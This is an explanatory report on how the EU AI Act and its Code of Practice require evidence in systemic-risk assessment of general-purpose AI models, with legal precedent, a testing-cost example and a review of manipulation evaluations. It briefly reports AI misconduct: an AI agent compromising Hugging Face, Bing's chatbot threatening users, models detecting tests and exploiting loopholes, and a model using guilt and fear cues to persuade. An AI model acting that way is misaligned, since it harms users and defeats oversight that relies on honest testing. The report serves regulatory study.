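# Scientific evidence standards in systemic-risk assessment under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

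## What the AI Act requires and where it needs evidence

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot, and sorts them by the risk they pose. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers build such products on. Every company that supplies one of these models in the EU must document it. Companies that supply the most advanced models must also find out whether a model could do harm on a very large scale, and reduce the risk if it could. The Act's term for this kind of risk is "systemic risk".

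To carry out that duty, a provider has to estimate things nobody can observe directly, such as how likely a new model is to help someone break into a hospital's network and how much damage would follow. It infers these from tests, experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgement. The Act does not specify which kinds of evidence count or how much is enough. Two providers could therefore run different tests on similar models, reach opposite conclusions about the same risk, and each arguably have followed the law.

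### The definitions

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can do many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, uses a cruder test. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary, the Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images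 or video from text.

The top tier is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Three definitions in Article 3 carry the weight, and the third draws on the first two:

- **Risk** (Article 3(2)) is "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" with how severe that harm would be.
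- **High-impact capabilities** (Article 3(64)) are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" the leading general-purpose models.
- **Systemic risk** (Article 3(65)) is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the businesses and users who build on the model.

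Almost every part of the Act's definition of systemic risk requires evidence to apply. Showing that a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities requires comparing the most advanced models with weaker ones and finding a difference that matters for harm. This comparison goes out of date as more advanced models are released. "Reasonably foreseeable" covers harm that has not happened yet, so a provider cannot clear a model merely by showing that it has caused no harm so far. The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A test score measures only the model, so assessors still have to infer from it how likely and how severe harm in the world would be.

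"Systemic risk" has a second meaning that causes confusion. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that international experts write for governments, uses "systemic risks" for broad social effects of AI, such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy, whether or not they are specific to the most advanced models.

### The duties

All providers of general-purpose models have the basic duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of top-tier models have four further duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision kept online by a non-profit organisation, gives them in full:

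1. to evaluate the model under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly;
2. to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, together with their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
3. to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
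4. to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Most of the difficulty with evidence lies in the first two. Timing adds to it, because *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, emphasises evaluating a model before it first reaches the market, when only a small group of people has used it. Providers must still keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. It is also somewhat optimistic to expect "standardised protocols", since the companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models recognise in it that finding the most effective methods for safety "remains an evolving challenge".

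### The Code and its legal status

That code is the Commission's main way of supplying the detail the Act leaves out. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security Chapter (from here on, the Code) deals with systemic risk. Its text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

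Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign. A signature changes how a provider shows that it complies. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Only the standard, once it exists, will create a legal presumption that the provider conforms. The Code gives weaker assurance, although the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

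According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code, from which they may withdraw at any time. Other providers have to report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore likely to be the standard of comparison even for companies that reject it.

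The European Commission's running list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The list does not show which chapters each of the 21 signed. Several are small companies, and a provider that has no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. That chapter therefore probably constrains well under 22 companies. The Code's chairs drafted it on the assumption that between 5 and 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Meta had not signed as of the end of July 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

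### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It spent the intervening year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that it did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

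The AI Office can now demand information, require a provider to mitigate a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *Article 92* also lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaching the Act's rules, giving misleading answers to a request for information, and refusing access for an evaluation. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice.

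In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that dialogue remains the "first tool of choice" and that formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The AI Office used those powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

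It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough staff to judge the answers. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team. The chairs of the Code had recommended 100 for that team a year earlier. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, but its ability to judge the answers will still depend heavily on how well providers present their evidence.

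### Four steps, four factual questions

The Code turns the general duty to "assess and mitigate" into a sequence of steps, each ending in a decision that depends on a question of fact. A signatory must complete the whole sequence at least once before placing a model on the market, and again when circumstances change enough. Between these full assessments, the signatory runs lighter checks, such as automated tests at set points in training.

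| Step | Decision | Factual question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Which risks to study, and in which scenarios | By what routes could this model cause harm on a large scale? |
| 2. Analyse | What probability and severity to assign to each risk | What can the model do, and what would follow from that outside a test? |
| 3. Decide acceptability | Whether to go ahead with development, release or use | Is the model below the limit the provider set in advance, allowing for errors of measurement? |
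| 4. Mitigate and reassess | Which safeguards to add, or whether to hold the model back | How far do the safeguards lower the risk when someone tries to defeat them? |

To **identify** systemic risks, the provider always includes four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It compiles other possible risks from research, experience with similar models, incidents, and communications from the AI Office and its scientific panel, then decides which are systemic. For each identified risk, it writes scenarios describing concretely how the harm could occur.

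In the analysis step, the provider collects background information, tests the model, and builds a risk model that describes how a capability could lead to harm. It uses these to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and continues monitoring after release. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". This freedom is understandable given the state of the science, but it makes different providers' estimates hard to compare. Under the Code, the depth of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk, but the provider only learns how large the risk is by assessing it, so a brief first look that finds little can become the reason for not looking further.

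The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with what Verfassungsblog (2025) describes as its "own pre-determined acceptance criteria". For the specified risks, these criteria must include measurable levels, called systemic risk tiers, which the provider defines mainly by capability. The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code does not set the level, but it requires the provider to justify its choice and to proceed only if it judges the risks from the model acceptable.

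**Mitigate and reassess.** If the risks are not acceptable, the provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, tighten security against theft, or keep the model off the market. The provider then repeats the process from the first step, because a safeguard counts only for its effect on the risk, which is another factual question.

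The provider reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it must create before placing the model on the market. The report must justify in detail the decision to treat the risks as acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The second requirement is more demanding, because a provider that cannot name any finding that would change its decision has probably not based that decision on evidence.

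### How an early error carries through

The later steps depend heavily on the first, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a provider has trained a model that programs better than its predecessors and can work for hours without supervision. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the provider cannot leave it out. But it has latitude over the scenarios, because their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate". Its team writes only one, in which a criminal with few technical skills asks the model for help with malicious software. The team omits a scenario in which the model itself carries out the attack, moving from machine to machine through a company's network.

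The tests in the second step follow from the scenario. The team gives the same programming task to novices with and without the model, and finds only a small difference. The experiment may be flawless, but the risk model must be based on the scenarios, so it also describes a novice with a chatbot, and the team estimates the risk as "low".

In the third step, the team compares this result with its tier, which it has defined as substantial help to a novice, and finds that the model falls below it. The team adds a safety margin in case its testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. But the margin allows only for error in measuring help to novices, so even doubling it would not show what the model can do alone.

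The fourth step therefore achieves little. The provider might filter requests to write malware but not restrict customers who want to run the model unsupervised with network access. When it reassesses, it starts from the same list of scenarios. Each step follows properly from the one before, so an inspector who checked only the reasoning would find no fault.

The missing scenario is plausible. Soares reported that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in a cyber operation that nobody had expected. A team can also make the opposite error and credit its model with an ability it lacks. It may then block work that security professionals need without improving safety.

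The Code has some protection against this kind of mistake. Model evaluations must include open-ended testing to find behaviour no one had thought to look for. After release, the provider must take account of incidents and must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model. Only the open-ended testing is certain to happen before release, and the Code does not specify how much of it a provider must do.

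## How much evidence justifies action

The AI Act sets separate standards of proof for particular decisions about systemic risk, with no general standard covering them all. They differ in how much evidence is needed and who must supply it. Two general principles of EU law fill some of the gaps. The precautionary principle allows an authority to act before scientists have established whether a danger is real, and proportionality limits how burdensome the action can be.

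### Thresholds in the Act

| Decision | Who supplies the evidence | What the Act demands | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting a model from the top tier (Article 52) | Provider | "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The model escapes the systemic-risk duties |
| Reopening a designation (Article 52) | Provider | "objective, detailed and new reasons" | The Commission may reassess the model |
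| Raising an alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | "reason to suspect" | The Commission may investigate |
| Requesting mitigation (Article 93) | Commission | "serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission may ask the provider for safeguards |

A model can enter the systemic-risk tier without anyone showing that it is dangerous. A provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations has to notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the model stays in the tier unless the provider demonstrates that it presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", so pointing out that the evidence of danger is weak would probably not be enough. If the Commission has designated the model individually, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then offer reasons that have arisen since the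 decision.

The scientific panel can act on much less evidence. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, it may alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Suspicion is a low bar, but a general worry about advanced AI does not meet the requirement for a concrete, identifiable risk. The panel must describe the relevant facts and give its reasons. An alert does not restrict anyone, but it allows the Commission to use its investigative powers, which include evaluating the model.

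The Commission needs stronger evidence to request that a provider reduce a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request mitigation if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level. A panel alert or a newspaper report would therefore not be enough alone, but the Commission does not have to prove that harm has happened or will happen. It can also open a structured dialogue first and make the commitments a provider offers legally binding, which closes the case without determining how large the risk was.

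Article 93 lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as a separate power and does not require serious concern for its use. The only condition is the one that applies to every request under the article, "where necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission would need firmer evidence to ask for a better filter than to take a model off the market. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, since proportionality requires a stronger justification for a more severe measure.

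Suppose the panel receives a credible account of a model breaking into hospital software without help, which gives it reason to suspect a concrete risk. The AI Office then evaluates the model on similar software. If the model succeeds repeatedly, the Commission has a substantiated concern. If it fails every time, the case probably ends there. This arrangement makes sense when evidence is hard to gather, because a little evidence is enough to justify collecting more.

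The Act does not define these phrases, though, and none of them corresponds to a probability. The best guide to how a court would read them is how EU courts have treated other authorities that acted on incomplete evidence.

### The antibiotics cases

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, set out the conditions for precaution in two judgments on animal feed on 11 September 2002. Farmers had for years added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals gain weight faster. Doctors used some of the same drugs, or closely related ones, to treat people. Since the 1970s, many scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and that the resistance could pass to humans, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs.

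In December 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives and left four others on the market. Nobody had proved a link between their use in feed and resistance in humans, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued to annul the ban (case T-13/99). So did Alpharma, the largest European supplier of bacitracin zinc (T-70/99).

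*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) traces how the official scientific advice on virginiamycin came to favour Pfizer. Denmark had already banned the drug at home, relying on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use the related human medicines. The Commission asked its expert committee on animal nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wrote that a full risk assessment would have to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock. Days later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied only that the study added nothing new. The committee gave no opinion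 on bacitracin zinc, because nobody had asked it for one.

Both companies lost at every stage. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a press release that a transfer of resistance could not be excluded and that the consequences would be very serious. In the main proceedings the companies argued that the authorities were seeking "zero risk" and had put political expediency above science. The court rejected this argument.

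The court held first that expert advice does not bind the authority that asks for it. Scientists supply the analysis for decisions that politicians are responsible for. But an authority that departs from an opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion. The Council had met this condition, partly because it relied heavily on the committee's analysis and disagreed mainly about what to do. The committee's remark about the rat study did not count as an opinion because the committee gave no reasons for it. The court let the institutions assess that study themselves, though only as an exception, because they already knew enough about the subject to do so.

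Pfizer also argued that the harm would be small. It said that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, that newer antibiotics were on the way, and that resistant bacteria threatened only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that the risk had to be judged for the whole Community, that resistance is practically irreversible, that doctors need several drugs to choose from, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. Three scientific studies supported a link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans. None was definitive, but the court did not require the Council to wait for definitive evidence.

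The court let the institutions apply research on similar antibiotics and reports from international bodies to bacitracin zinc, a drug that the committee had never examined.

The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) also set a lower limit on the evidence required. A preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", and the risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts. Nobody can prove that an additive carries no risk, now or in the future, so if the bare possibility of harm were enough, an authority could ban any product it liked. Requiring proof of harm would be just as bad, because the authority would have to wait for the harm to occur.

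Between these limits the authority has considerable freedom. It must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are competent, independent and open about their work. It then decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and how long it might take to appear. The court intervenes only if the authority has made an obvious error, and it judges the decision by the information that was or should have been available at the time. The measure must also be proportionate. It helped the Council that its regulation described the ban as interim and open to reconsideration after further research.

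The virginiamycin evidence showed that a route to harm existed, but not how often bacteria took it or how many patients would suffer. A comparable finding for an AI model might be a controlled test in which the model completes a difficult step of a real attack. That would probably count as more than conjecture even if no criminal had ever used the model this way. An argument that future models might seize control probably would not, if it had no data from any existing model to support it.

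The comparison has limits. The Council could draw on decades of research into resistance, whereas a new AI model may be a few weeks old when its provider has to assess it. The Council was also making agricultural law, where EU courts allow unusually wide discretion. A court might review a Commission decision against a single company more closely.

### Precaution in the Code

In Recital 7 of the Code of Practice, signatory companies recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that they cannot yet assess completely because scientific data are missing or poor. Under the recital, when they identify risks, they should therefore extrapolate from how fast people are adopting models and how research is progressing.

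This fits the antibiotics cases fairly well. A trend across several generations of models is data, even if the projection turns out to be wrong. The consequence is also narrow, because the provider has to study more risks but does not have to treat an uncertain risk as unacceptable. The safety margin covers that part of precaution. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and people getting around the safeguards.

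Recital 1 states that signatories will often have to use state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. This phrase concerns which methods a provider uses. Despite its strict wording, it does not make release conditional on the proof of zero risk that the court considered impossible. A provider can use a simple test if it settles the question. For example, if a model cannot write a working program, a short test may be enough to rule out that it could run a cyberattack by itself. No short test could rule this out for a model that programs as well as the best, so the provider has to use the best methods available.

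The standards of evidence still favour caution. An EU authority can act without conclusive evidence that a risk exists, but a signatory needs conclusive evidence that a risk is absent before it may use weaker methods. In both cases, uncertainty counts against the company that makes the product.

In the antibiotics cases, the court reserved the decision about how much risk is too much for public authorities, and noted that even the scientific committee lacked the democratic legitimacy to make it. Under the Code, by contrast, the provider sets its own risk tiers and applies them to its own model, subject to the AI Office's review. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of calculating risk that puts their product in a lower class. It deals mainly with AI systems, and observes that neither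 the Commission's impact assessment for the Act nor its later guidelines prescribe a method for calculating risk. Providers of general-purpose models have the same incentive, and arguably a better opportunity, because they choose the thresholds as well as the method.

### How much testing is proportionate

Precaution can justify demanding tests before anyone has shown a danger, but it does not determine how many tests to demand or how costly they may be. EU law addresses those questions through the principle of proportionality, and AI Office staff have begun to work out what it means for evaluations. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, sets out a proposal. Nine of its authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, according to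 a notice on a Commission website (Knowledge4Policy, *New paper in Science*, 2026). They wrote in a personal capacity and the paper does not commit the office, but it is a good indication of how AI Office staff may approach a dispute over testing.

The proposal turns the three legal steps of proportionality into questions about a test:

- **Suitability:** does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
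- **Necessity:** is there a less burdensome test that would provide comparable information?
- **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

The burden includes computing power, the work of developing the test, and disruption to the provider's infrastructure or release plans, as Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* (2026) explains. Irregular is an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. The paper's working example is a set of benchmarks for finding software vulnerabilities. The example that follows uses the same subject to show how the steps work, with invented figures.

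Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models can find serious, previously unknown flaws in real software, and the AI Office wants to identify them. A cheap test, which gives the model puzzles with known answers, costs €20,000 per model. It flags 70% of the capable models, but also 30% of the others. In a demanding test, security experts spend weeks working with the model on real software. This test costs €400,000 per model and flags 95% of the capable models and 10% of the others. The office could require either test for every model, or require the demanding one only for models that the cheap one has flagged.

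| Approach, per 100 models | Total cost | Capable models found (of 20) | Other models wrongly flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | €2 million | 14 | 24 |
| Cheap test, then demanding test if flagged | €17.2 million | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| Demanding test | €40 million | 19 | 8 |

Both tests are suitable, because their results change what the office should believe. Before any test, a model has a 20% chance of being capable. That chance falls to about 10% if the cheap test does not flag the model (6 of the 62 unflagged models), and to about 1.4% if the demanding test does not flag it (1 of 73). The office could not justify requiring a quiz on security vocabulary that capable and incapable models passed equally often, however little it cost, because the chance would stay at 20%.

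A test passes the necessity step only if no alternative gives at least as much information for less burden. Economists call the set of such tests a Pareto frontier. A provider cannot defeat the demanding test at this step by pointing out that the cheap test is twenty times cheaper, because the cheap test misses six capable models where the demanding test misses one. But if somebody automated the experts' work and got the same accuracy for €150,000, the office could no longer insist on the expert version.

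Balancing is harder. Requiring the demanding test for every model costs €38 million more than requiring the cheap test and finds five additional capable models, at €7.6 million each. Whether that is excessive depends on the damage a missed model could do. But the demanding test also avoids false alarms for 16 harmless models, and each false alarm could delay a provider's release or lead to pointless restrictions. A more demanding test can therefore reduce the total burden on the industry.

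Testing in two stages costs less than half as much as giving every model the demanding test and raises very few false alarms, but it finds slightly fewer capable models than the cheap test alone. The experts never see the six capable models that the cheap test missed, and they wrongly clear 5% of the 14 that it flagged. If the office cares only about finding capable models, the two-stage approach is worse than the cheap test and costs more than eight times as much. If the office also cares about false alarms, the two-stage approach may be the best of the three. The necessity step therefore depends on a prior choice about which information matters, even though it looks purely technical.

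In practice nobody has error rates like these. To find out how often a test misses a capable model, researchers would need a better way to tell which models are capable, and often none exists. The two-stage figures also assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but if testers use a model poorly, both tests may miss the same ability. In response, Mougán and colleagues ask only that researchers who develop evaluations document how informative and how burdensome they are, and compare them with the alternatives. Until researchers do this, the AI Office will have to rely on its own judgement, and EU courts allow regulators some discretion where an assessment is complex.

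### The dispute over evidence-based policy

There is a wider debate about whether governments know enough about AI risks to impose strict rules. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers made a prominent case for restraint in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They hold that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They also call for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology.

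There are serious arguments for requiring strong evidence before acting. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting a chatbot will prevent little crime, however many criminals use chatbots. It will still hinder everyone who uses the chatbot for legitimate work. A government that builds an agency and a licensing system around the wrong risk will find them difficult to dismantle. Forecasts of catastrophe also have no track record. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them.

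The AI Act's definition of systemic risk already contains a test of marginal risk, because it compares the most advanced models with weaker ones. Bommasani and his co-authors would instead compare AI with all existing technology. A new model could explain an attack better than any older model while adding little to a good textbook. It would then show marginal risk under the Act's comparison but not under theirs.

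Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high bar would be reasonable if the existing evidence were a fair sample of the risks, but that it is not. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed its Bing chatbot after it threatened users in February 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure, so offensive sentences get more attention than slow changes in society. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

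Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to postpone regulation, and they show how closely some recent statements about AI resemble those companies' arguments. They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. That complaint is fair and a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not affect whether the argument about marginal risk is right. Most of the biases they list would lead a government to miss a risk. Researchers who study dangers have their own reasons to publish alarming results, so biased evidence could also lead a government to overstate one.

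The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules such as registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Companies will not volunteer all of this information, partly because lawyers advise them that a written record of a danger may later help someone who sues them.

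They list 15 rules of this kind. As of February 2025, they judged that the EU had nine in full and five in part, more than any of the other six jurisdictions they examined. The only one missing was a power for courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors require strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and in 2025 they argued in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Casper and colleagues do not ask for bans based on thin evidence. The two sides still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues consider the burden light, which is surely true of registering a model but may not be true of weeks of expert testing, so proportionality matters even for rules that only produce information.

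The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but two of its findings are relevant to deciding when to act. First, models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so waiting for more results will not necessarily bring more certainty. Second, in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that anyone would use the models this way, but the safeguards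 were a fairly modest, reversible measure that still allowed them to release the models. The dilemma is much less severe when such a measure is available, and most severe when the only effective response is to keep a model off the market.

### Where the Code can stop a release

Most of the Code consists of process rules, including Measures 2.1 to 3.5 on identifying and analysing risks. These measures are meant to find out whether the risks are real, so a provider cannot sensibly object that the risks are unproven. Some of them also counter the biases that Casper and colleagues describe. For example, when independent evaluators find a problem, the signatory normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days and may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the agreed conditions, which makes selective disclosure harder.

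Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, the measure can require it to withhold or recall the model. This is a heavy commitment for a company that has just paid to train a leading model, so both sides of the policy dispute would want good evidence behind such a decision. The Code lets the provider determine how good that evidence must be through the tiers and safety margin it sets.

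Measure 4.2 also blurs the distinction between the two kinds of rule, because it acts on evidence gathered under the process rules. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that gathering evidence is a slippery slope towards restrictions by saying that restrictions would follow only if policymakers found the evidence persuasive. Under the Code, however, evidence can stop a release without persuading any policymaker. If a test shows that a model has passed the highest risk tier the provider considers acceptable, the provider has committed not to release it until the risk is reduced. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer tests that are unlikely to detect a problem. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods is partly meant to prevent them from choosing such tests, but it works only if someone can tell whether a test is good or merely convenient for the provider.

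The burden of proof also shifts when a model is released. Before release, the provider has to satisfy itself that the risks are acceptable, so missing evidence should count against going ahead. After release, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, so a lack of evidence favours the model. If a provider reads mixed test results generously and releases the model, and the AI Office's own evaluation is inconclusive, the model would probably stay on the market unchanged, even though a more cautious provider with the same results would have held it back.

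In such a case, the Commission can also fine the provider for assessing its risks badly, which breaches the Act whether or not the model is dangerous. It may often be easier to show that an assessment was poor than that a model is a threat, but the AI Office would still need grounds for saying that a test did not measure what the provider claimed.

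## What makes a measurement of risk valid

Social scientists study things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and media bias, so they have worked for more than fifty years on how to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Their methods, known as measurement theory, separate the steps from an idea to a number, so a critic can identify the step where a test went wrong.

### From an idea to a score

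Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft and two American universities, apply measurement theory to AI. They distinguish four levels:

- The **background concept** is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
- The **defined concept** is one explicit definition, which specifies what observable things count as evidence of it.
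- The **instrument** is the procedure for collecting and scoring that evidence, such as a set of prompts, instructions for human raters and a rule for adding up their ratings.
- The **score** is what comes out when testers apply the instrument to a particular model.

Lawyers or members of the public can take part in a dispute about the definition without knowing how to run a test, because it concerns meaning, whereas a dispute about the instrument is technical. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Whoever writes the code then chooses the meaning, and nobody can tell which meaning the score reflects.

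A valid measurement of harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, depends heavily on how the term is defined. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes it as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. This is narrower than everyday usage, but it doesn't specify what a tester should count as distortion, so each provider has to decide that for itself.

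Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India formed opinions about public policy, investments or food supplements (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). About two thirds talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which argued for one side, and the rest read one-sided flip cards. A provider could also measure the risk of manipulation with APE, an automated test in which one AI model tries to persuade another that plays a user (*It's the Thought that Counts*, 2025).

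| Level | Akbulut and colleagues | *It's the Thought that Counts* |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Harmful influence on what people believe and do | The same |
| Defined concept | Influence that deliberately gets round a person's reasoning or weakens it | An attempt to persuade someone on a harmful topic, whether or not it succeeds |
| Instrument | Conversations with real people. An AI judge looks for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt, and participants state their beliefs and make choices that seem to cost them money | Conversations with a simulated user who starts out doubtful. An AI judge decides whether the model's latest message tries to persuade |
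| Score | Share of replies containing a cue, and the odds of a changed belief or action compared with the flip cards | How often the model tries to persuade |

Both designs are sound, but they could rank the same two models in opposite orders. A model that argues calmly and politely for a harmful claim would do badly on APE but might show none of the eight cues. One that refuses harmful topics but makes people feel guilty for not buying a supplement would do well on APE and badly in the DeepMind experiments.

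The choice of score matters even within one study. In the public-policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use such cues, against 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. People were also less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it used cues that appealed to fear or guilt. A provider would therefore treat the two versions very differently if it defined its systemic risk tier by the frequency of cues, but about equally if it used changes of belief.

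A small change to a test can also change what it measures. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) rewrote APE's instructions so that they no longer asked the model to persuade anyone. The small open model tested then did not try to persuade on plainly harmful topics in its first message. The rewritten test measures whether a model persuades unprompted, which matters more for loss of control than whether it will persuade on request, the behavior that APE originally measured and that matters if the concern is propagandists using the model.

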